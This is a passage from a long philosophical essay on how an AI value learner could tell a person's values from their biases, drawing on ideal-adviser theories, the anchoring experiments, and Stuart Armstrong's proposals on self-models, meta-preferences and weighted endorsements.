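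One way to limit the problem is to ask whether the actual person could come to accept the advice if someone explained it. Lonnie-Plus could say "you're dehydrated, and milk will make it worse", and Lonnie would probably ask for water. Galaxy Joe has no such explanation. Philip Pettit and Smith use a similar condition when they define an internal reason. As Tubert reports, they require that the actual person be able to recognize and respond to the fact that their rational self wants them to act in a certain way. Adopting the condition here would exclude galaxy Joe's machines, but also some good advice, because people sometimes can't appreciate a piece of music or a way of life until they have spent years with it.

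### Why improve the person at all

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks that a person's own attitudes determine what is good for them should look to improved attitudes. He compares idealizing a person to repairing a watch. We repair a watch because the time does not depend on its reading, and a watch in good order is more likely to be right. If the reading determined the time, any reading would be correct, and we would have no such reason to repair the watch.

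Enoch thinks this leaves defenders of the adviser with an awkward choice. They can say that the adviser is better at detecting what is good for the person, but then the good does not depend on the person's attitudes. If they say instead that it does depend on those attitudes, their only reason to improve the attitudes is to avoid embarrassing results, such as the conclusion that milk is good for Lonnie. Enoch exempts philosophers who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value. Sobel observes that many leading defenders, including Railton, have offered their accounts as revisions of this kind, so the objection applies to fewer of them than it first appears.

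Sobel's main reply is that the improvements do help the person detect facts, but these are facts about what the options are like. He describes a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might have each taster cleanse their palate between flavors, make sure the tasters are equally hungry, and vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste does not spoil the first spoonful. They want the taster to react only to the ice cream, and they need not have any view about which flavor ought to win. Similarly, someone who wants an option because of a false picture of it wants the option as they imagine it. Lonnie, for example, wants milk that will settle his stomach, and no milk in the hotel will do that.

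Sobel also doubts that defenders invented the adviser to get answers they already wanted, since an adviser whose opinions are so hard to discover would be a poor choice for rigging a theory. And he doesn't accept that only a person's actual desires connect them to their own good. Travelers who ask local people which restaurants are good don't feel that a dinner they enjoy is alien to them just because they had never heard of the dish.

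This is a good answer to Enoch, but it justifies only improvements that give the person a more accurate picture of the options. It does not explain why an adviser should also be calm, consistent or sympathetic. Sobel adds that an idealization loses this support to the extent that it can't guarantee a perfect forecast of what the options would be like. He had used the example of the first kisses to argue that it sometimes can't, and he accepts that his reply to Enoch doesn't answer such objections. The reply supports an adviser who corrects particular mistakes better than one who is supposed to know everything.

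### Choosing among the advisers

Philosophers idealize people in different ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some remove false beliefs, and others add full information or a vivid awareness of the circumstances. Others ask what the person would want after deliberating faultlessly from their existing motives, or if they were ideally virtuous. An ideally virtuous Huckleberry Finn would presumably want Huck to help Jim, but one who deliberated faultlessly from the motives Huck had on the raft might still want him to turn Jim in, depending on how strong Huck's loyalty to Missouri's rules was.

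Carlsmith gives the example of Denny, who already has the main facts. He is inclined to spend $10,000 on a new grand piano, although he knows that giving the money to an anti-malaria charity would be expected to save several lives. If he imagined those lives vividly enough, he would prefer to give the money away. An adviser chosen for his vivid imagination would therefore reject the drive to buy the piano, but one chosen for his detachment might not. We could say that vivid imagination is better than detachment, but the squash player needed an adviser who was less carried away by her feelings, and we would have to explain why Denny needs one who feels more strongly than he does.

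Arthur Ripstein argued that nobody can choose among these procedures without looking at their results, and that judging the results requires an independent standard. Sobel answers that accuracy can guide the choice without such a standard. Accuracy may rule out an adviser who has a false idea of what malaria does, but it is less clear that it settles how strongly a person should feel about facts they have right. Carlsmith considers three ways of making the choice and finds problems with each.

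Giving people full information is the most plausible candidate for a procedure that is best for everyone, whatever they want, but it does not determine how someone should resolve a conflict between two things they want for their own sake. It can also change them in ways they now oppose. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would convert her has to decide whether her idealized adviser should have read it. If he has, he will tell her that the book enlightened him, but if she keeps it from him, he is no longer fully informed.

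If we instead let the person choose the improvements, they may be as undecided about what sort of person they want to be as they are about anything else. This approach also gives their preferences about the procedure authority over all their other preferences, which needs the same defense that Watson demanded for second-order desires. And it leaves no room for them to be mistaken about the procedure, even though they might happily choose one that fixed their present opinions forever.

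We have to know which improvements to make to a person before we can let the improved version choose. Requiring the improved person to approve of the way he was made does not help much, because effective brainwashing could leave its victim grateful for it. Adding more checks leads to a regress like the one about endorsements. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself who think for a thousand years and have ten more copies review every step of their reasoning. He then wonders why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years.

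This would matter little if all the reasonable procedures gave the same result. Smith goes further and requires everyone's idealized desires to converge, since otherwise they would be too arbitrary to justify anything. He accepts that they may not converge, in which case nobody has any reasons of the kind he describes. Overton sees no obvious reason why rational revision should change all of a person's arbitrary desires, and he does not aim to want the same things as everyone else.

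Carlsmith hopes his possible advisers will agree on some things, even if not on everything. Few of them would want him to spend his life eating bricks, and he can learn from what most of them have in common. In the discussion of his essay, a reader suggested improving a person in small steps, with the person at each step approving the next. Carlsmith thought this a reasonable process to defer to. The reader admitted that even the apparently simple steps involve value judgments, since different steps could favor different sides of a conflicted person. Carlsmith concludes that people have to decide for themselves how much authority to give their hypothetical selves. That is a sensible way to use an adviser, but it means that someone has to make a value judgment before the procedure can sort any drives into values and biases.

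In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky put forward coherent extrapolated volition, the best-known proposal for having an AI idealize people's wishes. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had "grown up farther together" and were more like the people they wished to be, then act on the wishes that converged. Letting people's own wishes guide the improvements avoids imposing one ideal on everybody, but the outcome then depends on wishes that may conflict within a single person. The designers would have to decide how to weigh those wishes before the AI could begin.

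### Drives that facts can remove and drives that they cannot

Tubert draws a distinction that helps explain where the adviser is reliable. She calls a desire motivated if it depends on another desire through a piece of reasoning. For example, a person wants to take the number 5 bus because they want to go to the beach and believe the bus goes there. If it doesn't, they have no reason to take it. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a man wants to drink what is in his glass because he wants a gin and tonic and believes the glass contains one, but it contains petrol. His adviser will reject his desire to drink from the glass and keep his desire for gin.

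A motivated desire can go wrong because it rests on a false belief, as the man's does, or on bad reasoning about how to reach an end. It can also outlast the desire that produced it, as when a woman keeps working late to earn a promotion she stopped wanting years ago. In each case, the adviser can point to a particular mistake, and we can correct it without first settling what an ideal mind would be like. Lonnie's craving is one of these mistaken desires insofar as he wants milk in order to settle his stomach. The craving might persist after he learned the truth, since, as Railton admits, desires do not always change with beliefs. But he would then know that milk would make him feel worse, and a friend could bring him water with a clear conscience.

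Unmotivated desires do not depend on other desires in this way. Someone might wake up with a strong wish to spend the day at the beach, or crave pickles for no further purpose. Tubert argues that the adviser must accept these desires as part of the person's circumstances, because reasoning from other desires gives him no basis for criticizing them. This seems right for the pickle craving, but it is harder to accept in the case of Harriet, another of Carlsmith's characters, who has a sadistic desire for her co-worker to suffer and wishes she didn't have it.

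Harriet need not have made any mistake. She may know exactly how unhappy her co-worker would be, since that unhappiness is what she wants. If her adviser keeps the desire, his greater knowledge will only help him find better ways to satisfy it. If he rejects it because she disowns it, he is sorting it by her second-order volition, and his extra information adds nothing. Railton accepts that some people's good may include things that others find repulsive. He would rather call those things morally wrong than deny that they could benefit anyone.

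Smith wanted the adviser to be able to criticize such desires. In the argument that Overton reviews, a person looks for general desires that would justify their more specific ones, and revises the whole set until it is as coherent and unified as possible. Harriet might lose her cruel desires this way if most of what she wants for other people is kind. But someone with fewer kind desires could reach a coherent set by discarding the kind ones instead. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) says that his 1994 book gave the wrong answer to how anyone can criticize a desire of this kind, and he looks for a better one in the nature of agency.

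The man who eats cereal at eleven could be on either side of this line. If he eats because he believes that a full stomach helps him sleep, his adviser can correct him, and the craving is a bias for the same reason Lonnie's is. But he may know that the cereal keeps him awake and still want both the cereal and the sleep. His adviser then has no false belief to correct, and whether the craving counts as a bias depends on whether the adviser we imagine remembers how good the cereal tastes at night or how tired the man is in the morning.

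## Three chocolate prices and a person's model of themselves

Armstrong proposed taking the missing assumption from the picture people already have of their own and others' motives, rather than from the mind of a perfect adviser. His short July 2018 post, *Three anchorings*, describes three pairs of situations in which a single detail changes what people will pay for chocolates.

In one pair, people look at the last two digits of their US social security number and say whether they would pay that many dollars for the chocolates. They then name the price they would actually pay, and people with high digits name higher prices than people with low digits, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In another pair, one seller is polite and the other very rude, and people pay the rude seller less. In the third pair, one batch is delicious and the other disgusting, and people pay more for the delicious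 one.

All three pairs have the same form, so an observer who has only the prices cannot tell which differences are mistakes, as we would expect from the impossibility result. Armstrong nevertheless expects nearly everyone to call the effect of the number a bias and the effect of taste a preference. He expects more disagreement about the rude seller, because manners don't affect how good the chocolates are, but many people think it reasonable to take them into account. He infers that most people use similar models of one another, and hopes that AI systems could learn to make the same distinctions.

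Armstrong expects this agreement but cites no survey. His guesses about the number and the taste are hard to doubt, although he admits that "taste" is a loose synonym for "preference". The rude seller is less straightforward. Armstrong had mistyped a sentence so that people seemed to pay the rude seller more, and a reader wondered whether someone that rude must have great chocolate to still be in business. Armstrong doubted that people would reason this way in an experiment. But anyone who did would be treating rudeness as evidence that the chocolate tasted good, and they could accept it as a reason to pay more without caring about manners.

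### The social security number experiment

The example of the number comes from an experiment by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, reported in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). At the first meeting of a market research class, they showed 55 business students six products with an average retail price of about $70: luxury chocolates, two wines, a book and two computer accessories. For each product, the students said whether they would buy it at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay.

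The students' answers could cost them money. A random device decided whether the yes-or-no answer or the stated price counted. If the stated price counted, a second draw set the selling price, and the student bought the product only if that price was within their stated limit. Someone who overstated their limit might have to pay more than the product was worth to them, and someone who understated it might miss a bargain, so students did best to state their true limit.

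Students with digits in the lowest fifth would pay an average of $9.55 for the chocolates, and those in the highest fifth would pay $20.64. For a cordless keyboard, the averages were $16.09 and $55.64. Yet nearly all of the students valued the keyboard above the cordless trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one.

So each student's list of prices looks sensible by itself. A value learner that saw only one list would infer that the student likes good wine and has a use for a keyboard, with no sign that a number had raised or lowered every price. The student would probably notice nothing odd either, because the effect appears only when someone compares students with different digits.

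Another experiment in the same paper makes it harder to attribute the effect to ignorance of the product. Ariely and colleagues played an unpleasant high-pitched sound to 132 people, most of them students, then asked some whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. When participants later stated the least they would accept to hear the sound for various lengths of time, the 10-cent group averaged about 40 cents and the 50-cent group about 60 cents. They had all just heard the sound, so an adviser like Lonnie-Plus could not have corrected their prices by telling them what it was like.

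### Later replications

Other researchers have had mixed results. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the procedure in a laboratory with computer-generated random numbers. When 79 students set selling prices for six products, the correlations between number and price ranged from −0.108 to 0.207, compared with 0.319 to 0.516 in the original study. The correlation for chocolates was −0.096. The correlations were also close to zero when another group set buying prices.

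*The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) did find the effect. In its first study, of 116 students, each extra dollar in the number raised the average price by 19 cents. The price of the chocolates rose only from $9.58 in the lowest fifth of numbers to $12.04 in the highest, and its correlation with the number could easily have been due to chance. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, reports that one of its writers successfully repeats the original study with his class every year.

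One possible explanation is that the number affects people only when they think it is informative. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2019), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, had 316 people roll a ten-sided die twice to produce a price for a bottle of wine, which made it obvious that the price was random. Those who rolled higher prices then asked an average of €6.07 for the bottle, and those who rolled lower ones asked €5.79, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Ioannidis and colleagues also compared earlier experiments that used real payments. They found no effect where the number was plainly random and a sizable effect where people could have taken it as a hint. In one experiment that Yoon and colleagues describe, 34 percent of participants thought their social security number was informative.

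This explanation is still open to dispute. Yoon and colleagues found that it made no difference whether students took the number from their social security number or drew it from a deck of cards. Ioannidis and colleagues object that the instructions did not rule out a link between the cards and the true price. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, an analysis of 2,601 results from many kinds of numerical judgments, finds a large effect overall, but a smaller effect or none when the numbers were random or when people had incentives.

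These findings affect how we sort the drive. A student who pays more because she takes the digits for a hint about the shop price has made the same sort of mistake as Lonnie. We can correct her by telling her where the number came from, without needing a theory of her motives. Armstrong's example needs a price that moves even though the person sees no reason for it to. Such cases may be less common than the original figures suggest, but the example still shows how his criterion works.

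### A forecast that leaves out the number

Armstrong sets out the criterion in *Beyond algorithmic equivalence*, where he describes an agent whose valuation of an object depends partly on a random number. In its simplest form, the price the agent will pay is

*P*(*x*, *n*) = *V*(*x*) + *A*(*n*),

where *V*(*x*) depends only on the object *x*, and *A*(*n*) is the amount that the number *n* adds. Before seeing the number, the agent forecasts its own choice in order to plan ahead. The forecast is simply *V*(*x*), because the agent doesn't realize that the number will affect it. Armstrong suggests that we could treat this picture as the correct account of what the agent values. The agent's reward is then the reward it models itself as having, and the effect of the number is a bias.

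Suppose a woman would pay $10 for a box of chocolates, plus ten cents times any number she has just considered. After the number 20 she will pay $12, and after 80 she will pay $18. If we ask her the day before, she says $10 whatever the number turns out to be. A helper who bought her the chocolates for $14 because the woman had just seen an 80 would therefore have overpaid by $4, even though she would have bought them at that price herself.

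The same comparison between prices and forecasts can be made for taste and manners, again with invented figures:

| What differs | What she pays | What she forecasts | The influence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number is 20 or 80 | $12 or $18 | $10 in both cases | a bias |
| The chocolates are delicious or disgusting | $10 or $1 | $10 or $1 | a value |
| The seller is polite or rude, and she expects to care | $10 or $7 | $10 or $7 | a value |
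| The seller is polite or rude, and she expects not to care | $10 or $7 | $10 in both cases | a bias |

She pays the same prices in the last two rows, and only her model of herself differs. Such differences may explain some of the disagreement that Armstrong expects about the rude seller, since two people who argue about whether manners should affect the price may each be describing themselves correctly.

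Armstrong later used a variation to show that the criterion depends on how the agent reaches its price. The agent watches a film in which someone spins a wheel that stops at £0.01 or £100, or a film that reveals whether a chocolate bar contains nuts. It then offers £1 or £3 for the bar. One part of the agent lists what matters about the purchase, and another part turns the list into a price. In a humanlike agent, the list includes the nuts but not the wheel, although the wheel still affects the price. Its liking for nuts is a preference, and the effect of the wheel is a bias. A second agent offers the same prices, but its list includes the wheel and leaves out the nuts. Armstrong accepts that for this agent the effect of the wheel is a preference and the effect of the nuts is a bias, though he wouldn't call the agent human.

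With a real person, we would first have to find their model of themselves. A reader objected that someone's head also contains models of other people. A woman choosing a present for her brother thinks about his love of nuts, but that doesn't make it one of her own values. We need a further assumption to say which model in her head is of herself.

### Covering up the number

The simple comparison stops working when the woman learns about anchoring. She can then correctly forecast that she will pay $12 after a 20 and $18 after an 80. If everything in her forecast counted as a value, reading about the bias would turn it into a value. The late-night eater poses the same problem, since he knows that he will eat the cereal.

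In Armstrong's stronger version, the agent can stop its future self from seeing the number. It does so when it is aware of the number's effect, but does nothing when it is unaware. Armstrong thinks this makes it very reasonable to say that the agent opposes the effect and to classify the effect as a bias.

To see why, suppose the chocolates cost $14. The woman's number is equally likely to be 20 or 80, and for $1 she can have someone cover it before she looks. If she has it covered, she will pay at most $10 for the chocolates, so she won't buy them. If she looks, she will buy them after seeing an 80 but not after seeing a 20.

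Paying $1 to cover the number makes sense if the chocolates are still worth $10 to her after she sees an 80, because buying them then loses her $4, an average loss of $2 over the two numbers. But if the number really makes them worth $18 to her, buying them gains her $4, an average gain of $2, and covering the number would lose her that gain as well as the dollar. So if she pays to cover it, she is acting as though the effect were a bias.

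Someone who covered every number, whether or not they had heard of anchoring, might just dislike numbers. But if the woman starts covering them only after she learns how they affect her prices, a better explanation is that she dislikes that effect.

Like the late-night eater's request to hide the cereal, the woman's decision to cover the number is evidence of what she wants only if we assume that she plans sensibly once she knows about the effect. Most people would grant that assumption. It is weaker than assuming that she always chooses well, because it applies only to her decision about whether to look.

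### Avoiding something one values

People also take precautions against drives they would be sorry to lose. A woman who lives in a small apartment may stay away from the animal shelter because she knows she would come home with a dog. If we treated her affection for dogs as a bias, we might stop showing her the pictures of her sister's puppy that she loves to see. Similarly, a judge may step aside from her brother's trial to keep her love for him from affecting the verdict, without wishing she loved him less.

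Both women object to what a drive would do to a particular decision. Without further evidence, their avoidance shows only that. A helper who concludes more makes the same mistake as someone who infers from the squash player's departure that she doesn't really want to congratulate her opponent. The narrow conclusion is enough for the chocolates, because anchoring has no other role in the woman's life that she might want to keep. Affection does have such a role in the other woman's life, so we would have to look at how she treats dogs and her family the rest of the time.

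Even the narrow conclusion can classify the wrong drive as a bias. A soldier guarding prisoners might avoid looking at their faces because he knows that pity would make him disobey a cruel order. By the stronger version of the criterion, his pity is a bias in that decision. Frankfurt's rule led to the same verdict about Himmler's men, but here we reach it from what the soldier does, without asking him what he approves of.

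We learn less when someone takes no precautions, because they may not know about the influence, or a precaution may cost more than it saves. Looking at the number costs the woman with the chocolates only $2 on average, so she would be foolish to pay $3 to cover it, but that doesn't mean she welcomes its effect on her.

### When the self-model is wrong

A self-model can also leave out something the person values. Suppose a widower walks a mile to a bakery every morning. He believes he goes for the bread, and he predicts that he would be just as happy to have it delivered. His daughter arranges a delivery, and within a week he is miserable because he misses talking to the baker. By the simple criterion, whatever else drew him to the shop was a bias, because his self-model left it out, just as the woman's forecast left out the number.

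Vanity can produce the same omission. A man gives $100 to a theater when the program lists its donors and $40 when it doesn't, but he forecasts that he would give $100 either way. If he would be ashamed to learn that he wants recognition, calling the wish a bias seems fair. But he may take great pleasure in seeing his name in print and not like to think of himself that way. His forecast is the same in both cases. Vanity can also add values that a person doesn't have. If he pictures himself as a lover of opera but sleeps through every performance, the criterion still counts opera among his values.

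Huckleberry Finn's self-model was more seriously wrong. It did not include a loyalty strong enough to stop him from reporting Jim, so the criterion treats that loyalty the same way as the effect of a random number.

We can try to correct these mistakes by telling the person what their self-model has left out. The widower would probably agree at once that he had gone for the company, whereas hardly anyone who learned about anchoring would decide that they had wanted to follow the number all along. This separates the two cases well, but it is a form of the endorsement test, because it asks people whether they accept an influence once they know about it. A more accurate self-model gives the person better information, but they still have to decide whether to accept the influence. Armstrong left it to later posts to say whether his definition was justified, how anyone could get access to self-models,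 and what to do about the errors and contradictions in them.

### Other things people call biases

Anchoring suits the criterion because it is a separate influence that people seldom notice and have little reason to want. Armstrong later pointed out that the word "bias" also covers many other things. Priming, where an earlier experience makes one feature of a choice more noticeable, works in much the same way as anchoring if the effect is real, so the simple comparison between forecast and choice should work for it too.

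A prejudice has the form of a preference for one group of people over another. Many people disown their prejudices and leave them out of their self-models, so the criterion classes those prejudices as biases, as these people would want. But if a landlord refuses tenants from a certain country, predicts that he will do so and does nothing to stop himself, the criterion counts his prejudice as a value. That may accurately describe what he wants, but his tenants have good reason to call the prejudice a bias in another sense, because it is unfair to them.

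Weakness of will gives some short-term wants more weight than the person thinks they should have. The late-night eater may value cereal and object only to how much weight it gets at eleven. His objection doesn't show in his forecast, because he expects to give in, but it does show when he asks his wife to hide the box. The stronger version therefore fits his case better than the simple one, but it should lead us to give his want for cereal less weight at night, not to ignore it altogether.

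Some errors are not drives. A chess player who misses a winning move because she runs out of time has not given in to a drive. She could not have predicted the particular mistake, because to know which move she would miss, she would already have had to find it. Her self-model therefore leaves the error out, which makes it a bias under the criterion, but we learn nothing new about her motives from it, since we already knew that she wanted to win.

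Other influences change a person's self-model as well as their choices. If recommendations lead a man to increasingly extreme political videos, he may at first expect to stop after one or two and later expect to watch them all evening. The criterion would classify his taste for them as a bias at the start and a value at the end. We would need something other than these self-models to decide which one to use.

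A drive can even be a bias in one sense while the person fully endorses it. Someone who wants to travel and also wants to save for a house may approve of both wants, but any single plan for her money has to sacrifice part of one of them. Her wish to travel pulls her away from a plan that favors the house, so relative to that plan we could call the wish a bias, even though she has never disowned it. If she predicts that she will spend some years saving and others traveling, her model of herself is accurate, but she still can't tell from it how much of her next paycheck should go to the house.

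## Bacon or slimness: a value learner that asks and then weighs

The woman who wants both to travel and to buy a house needs to know how much each want should count. Between about 2016 and 2019, Armstrong wrote a series of posts on how a value learner could turn one person's conflicting wants into a single reward function. The learner would find out what the person wants, including their meta-preferences (preferences about which preferences to have or how to weigh them), and then combine it all. In the earliest version, a meta-preference could turn a drive into a bias outright, but in later versions it only changes how much the drive counts.

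### When the higher level always wins

*Learning (meta-)preferences*, which Armstrong had written by September 2016, starts from the wants that a person's choices suggest and corrects them with a bias term. The person's higher-order preferences alone determine this correction, so something is a bias only if the person disowns it at some level. They may disown a factor that affects their decisions, such as a prejudice or a passing worry, or they may want their decisions to have a property that is now missing, such as consistency from week to week.

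When levels conflict, the higher one overrides the lower. A woman who hates putting off her work has a second-order preference against procrastination. If she finds that her best ideas come while she is putting things off, she may form a third-order preference for keeping some of it, and the learner would then leave that part alone. Armstrong allows one more level, the fourth, counting ordinary wants as the first. He stops there because he suspects an endless series might not converge.

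He tests the scheme on a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. A waitress offers Morgenbesser apple or blueberry pie, and he orders apple. She comes back to say there is also cherry, and he replies that in that case he will have the blueberry. Most people would like to avoid choosing this way, and would endorse a rule that the choice between two options should not depend on a third option they don't take.

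But suppose a guest takes the second-largest slice of cake so as not to seem greedy. If the host had already eaten the largest slice, that slice would be the largest left, and the guest would take a smaller one. His choice between the two remaining slices depends on a slice he was never going to take, just as Morgenbesser's choice depended on the cherry pie. If he endorses the rule that a third option shouldn't change a choice between two others, his politeness is a bias.

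Armstrong's remedy is to go up another level, where the guest can endorse his manners over the rule. This works if he has such a preference, but a guest who has never noticed the conflict doesn't, and a learner that followed his stated rule would treat his manners as a bias to correct. Armstrong hoped that a good enough learner would generate the cake example on its own and correctly predict that people would side with the polite guest.

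We could also avoid the conflict by describing the options differently. If one option is "the largest slice on the plate" and another is "a slice that leaves a larger one for somebody else", the guest keeps the same preferences and breaks no rule. But somebody has to decide that greed belongs in the description of a slice of cake and that cherry pie does not belong in the description of an apple pie. That is the same kind of judgment as deciding that the time of day is a good reason to choose cereal over curry.

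A more general fault of the strict ranking is that a passing third-order whim can overrule a lifelong second-order conviction. Armstrong saw that he might need to weigh preferences against meta-preferences, but in 2016 he did not know how.

### Weights in place of ranks

He had an answer by 2018. In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, he gives up on finding an elegant solution and looks for an adequate one. The result must not be a disaster by the person's current values, and any strong value or meta-value must strongly influence it unless the person's other values point strongly the other way.

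The post's running example is a person who likes bacon but wants to stay slim. If they always indulge, they get a bacon reward of 1 and a slimness reward of 0. If they never indulge, the rewards are reversed. Given the right normative assumptions, a learner can tell that both wants are real, because the person sometimes eats bacon or longs to, but also feels sad about gaining weight and ashamed of their lack of discipline, and takes precautions against temptation.

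Armstrong writes each value as a statement that the person might accept, such as "I like eating bacon", and gives it two kinds of number:

- The weight, *w*(*v*), is how strongly the person accepts the value *v*. It cannot be negative.
- The endorsement, *e*(*u*, *v*), runs from −1 to 1. It is how far the person, in holding the value *u*, approves or disapproves of the value *v*. Values can endorse rewards in the same way.

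In a comment on the post, Sotala said he was confused that Armstrong gives a value zero weight when someone considers and rejects it, because he would have expected a negative weight. Armstrong replied that he wanted to distinguish "I want to be thin", "I want to be fat" and "I don't want to care about my weight". Someone with the third attitude rejects the slimness reward, so the learner reduces that reward's weight, but never below zero. If the reward's weight were negative, the learner would try to make the person fatter, when they only wanted to stop caring.

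A harder problem is that values can disown one another in a circle. For this Armstrong gives a rule that he introduces by saying it contains no real insight:

1. Put all of the person's values in some order.
2. Let the first value keep its own weight.
3. Give each later value its own weight plus the endorsements from all the values before it, each multiplied by the adjusted weight of the value it comes from. If the total is negative, make it zero.
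4. Do this for every possible order and average the results.

In symbols, the adjusted weight of a value *v* in one order is

*A*(*v*) = max(0, *w*(*v*) + Σ *e*(*u*, *v*) *A*(*u*)),

where the sum covers every value *u* that comes before *v*.

Suppose a man's liking for bacon has a weight of 0.5 and his wish for self-control has a weight of 0.8. When he thinks as a lover of bacon, he finds his self-control joyless, and when he thinks as a disciplined person, he finds the bacon shameful. The endorsement is therefore −0.5 in each direction. These numbers are invented, and only their proportions matter.

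| Order | Bacon | Self-control |
|---|---|---|
| Bacon first | 0.5 | 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55 |
| Self-control first | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.675 |

His liking for bacon loses two fifths of its weight and his wish for self-control about a sixth, but neither becomes a bias in the sense of something to ignore.

To see how this affects his breakfast, we multiply the bacon reward by the weight for bacon and the slimness reward by the weight for self-control, then add the two products. We also invented the rewards for the middle rows, assuming that the first few rashers in a week give most of the pleasure and do little harm.

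| He eats bacon | Bacon reward | Slimness reward | Total before endorsements | Total after endorsements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Twice a week | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.01 | 0.74 |
| Once a week | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Never | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

The endorsements reduce the bacon the learner buys from two breakfasts' worth a week to one. The 2016 version would buy none if we put the man's wish for self-control at the higher level.

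A reader of the post proposed handling circles by repeated adjustment instead of averaging over orders. The learner would adjust every weight by the endorsements, then adjust the original weights again using the new results, and continue until the numbers settle. For this man they settle at about 0.13 for bacon and 0.73 for self-control, and the best diet then has no bacon. The reader noted that the numbers may never settle. If two values have equal weight and each counts fully against the other, both alternate forever between zero and full weight. This is an arithmetic version of the regress of higher-order desires, since the result depends on the step at which we stop. Armstrong's averaging always gives an answer, and here it gives each value half its original weight.

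So the same man, with the same attitudes, gets bacon once a week or never, depending on a technical choice he has probably never thought about. Armstrong would say that both diets are adequate, which seems right for bacon. He also lets people's preferences about the method change it, though he doubts that many people have such preferences and suspects that most who do want to favor a particular ordinary value.

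### Strong sympathy and strong cravings

Armstrong still used weights in *Full toy model for preference learning* (2019), where he works through the whole process for an imaginary robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs from a conveyor belt into bins. The robot has many preferences about where these objects should be, and some of them make little sense when combined. It also has a meta-preference that only preferences about the bins should matter. This meta-preference outweighs two preferences about the conveyor belt, so it removes them. Another meta-preference, for treating cubes and eggs alike, is too weak to make the robot's preferences fully symmetrical, so they end up almost symmetrical.

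A meta-preference therefore overrides a conflicting preference only if it is strong enough. In Armstrong's other work from that year, for example, a vague wish to meet some formal standard need not overrule a strong love for a particular person or a feeling of empathy for an enemy.

Suppose Huckleberry Finn's sympathy for Jim has a weight of 0.8 and his sense of duty to Jim's owner has a weight of 0.5, and his duty makes him disown his sympathy completely, with an endorsement of −1. Under the 2018 rule, his sympathy keeps its weight of 0.8 in one order and falls to 0.3 in the other. The average is 0.55, which is still more than the weight of his duty. A learner that followed this rule would help him hide Jim, whereas one that used the plain endorsement test would help him hand Jim over.

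But the same numbers could describe an addict whose craving has a weight of 0.8 and whose resolution to quit has a weight of 0.5, and the craving would win too. The rule uses only the strength of each drive and the person's approval of it, so it cannot let Huck's sympathy win without also letting any equally strong and equally disowned craving win.

Averaging over the orders also protects cravings. Each value comes first in some orders and keeps its full weight there, so a value that starts with a positive weight never averages to zero. If only one of the addict's values counts against his craving, the craving keeps at least half its weight, however much he hates it. For example, a craving with a weight of 0.6, opposed by a hatred with a weight of 0.9, has an average weight of 0.3.

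We could instead record his hatred as disowning the reward from the drug, just as someone can disown the slimness reward. The learner would then subtract 0.9 from 0.6, get a negative number, and give the drug no weight. An addict who says "I don't want to want this" could mean either, and wouldn't expect the difference to decide whether the learner counts his craving.

The rule could still separate the addict from Huck if the weights did not simply measure the strength of each drive. In the 2018 post, a weight is how strongly the person accepts a statement. The addict might feel a violent craving but barely accept the statement "I want heroin in my life". The craving then starts with a low weight, and the rule gives a sensible answer. But in that case the learner has done most of the sorting before it applies the rule, by finding out what the person accepts.

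### Short questions that come first

Few of a person's preferences are in their mind at any moment. A man explaining a tax form to his sister isn't thinking about music or politics, but he could tell us what he likes if we asked. *One-step hypothetical preferences* describes how a learner could find such preferences. The learner would work out how the person would react to a one-step hypothetical, a short question that makes them judge a new case while changing them as little as possible. A friend's remark or something on television could also prompt the judgment. The person doesn't have to reply, because only their mental judgment matters.

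Armstrong keeps the questions short because a long description could sway the person. He also requires each question to be the first the person is asked in some brief period, such as a week, so that earlier questions do not influence the judgment. Both conditions limit how far the learner can change the values it is meant to learn.

The learner can still ask about topics that are new to the person. One of Armstrong's examples is whether Neanderthals should have human rights if someone discovered a living tribe of them. He describes such questions as the first tentative step of coherent extrapolated volition. The learner asks what the person would think on first meeting a problem, not what they would think if they were much cleverer. This avoids the problem of an adviser who has turned into someone else, because the actual person answers.

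In *Simple and composite partial preferences*, Armstrong considers whether he would give up one life to save a valuable artefact in a cathedral that millions of people would enjoy. Even this short question makes him think about how much visitors would enjoy the cathedral and its other art without the artefact, how that compares with the rest of a human life, and how his answer would change if the risk of death were lower. He guesses that the artefact isn't worth a life. But he doesn't want a learner to record this answer as a single preference, because it combines many simpler ones, including some meta-preferences.

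Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, imagines a learner that estimates how much someone would pay for a small violin. Suppose it had the person's answer to every possible question, each asked as if it were the first. Nobody could collect these answers in practice, because a person can be asked only one first question. The prices would be scattered around an average of about 5.5, and would vary with the time of day and with whether the question accurately described the violin as handmade. To settle on one price, the learner would have to determine whether the person's evening self represents them best, and whether they really care about handmade things or just respond warmly to the word. The person's meta-preferences would help to answer both questions.

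In practice, the learner could ask only once or perhaps twice before the questions changed how the person felt about the violin. Armstrong suggests that it could make up for this by studying how the person values other objects. If they usually name higher prices in the evening, it can allow for that when it gets a single price for the violin at nine o'clock.

A reader asked why Armstrong treats the later answers as the tainted ones, since people usually think their opinions improve with longer thought. This is a serious problem for using one-step hypotheticals in the endorsement test, because the test relies on reflection and a one-step hypothetical leaves very little time for it. Short questions protect people from being swayed by the questioner, but they also leave their existing prejudices in place. If we asked Huck on the raft whether he approved of his sympathy for Jim, he would quickly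 give the answer he had learned in Missouri.

### Whether the question makes the preference

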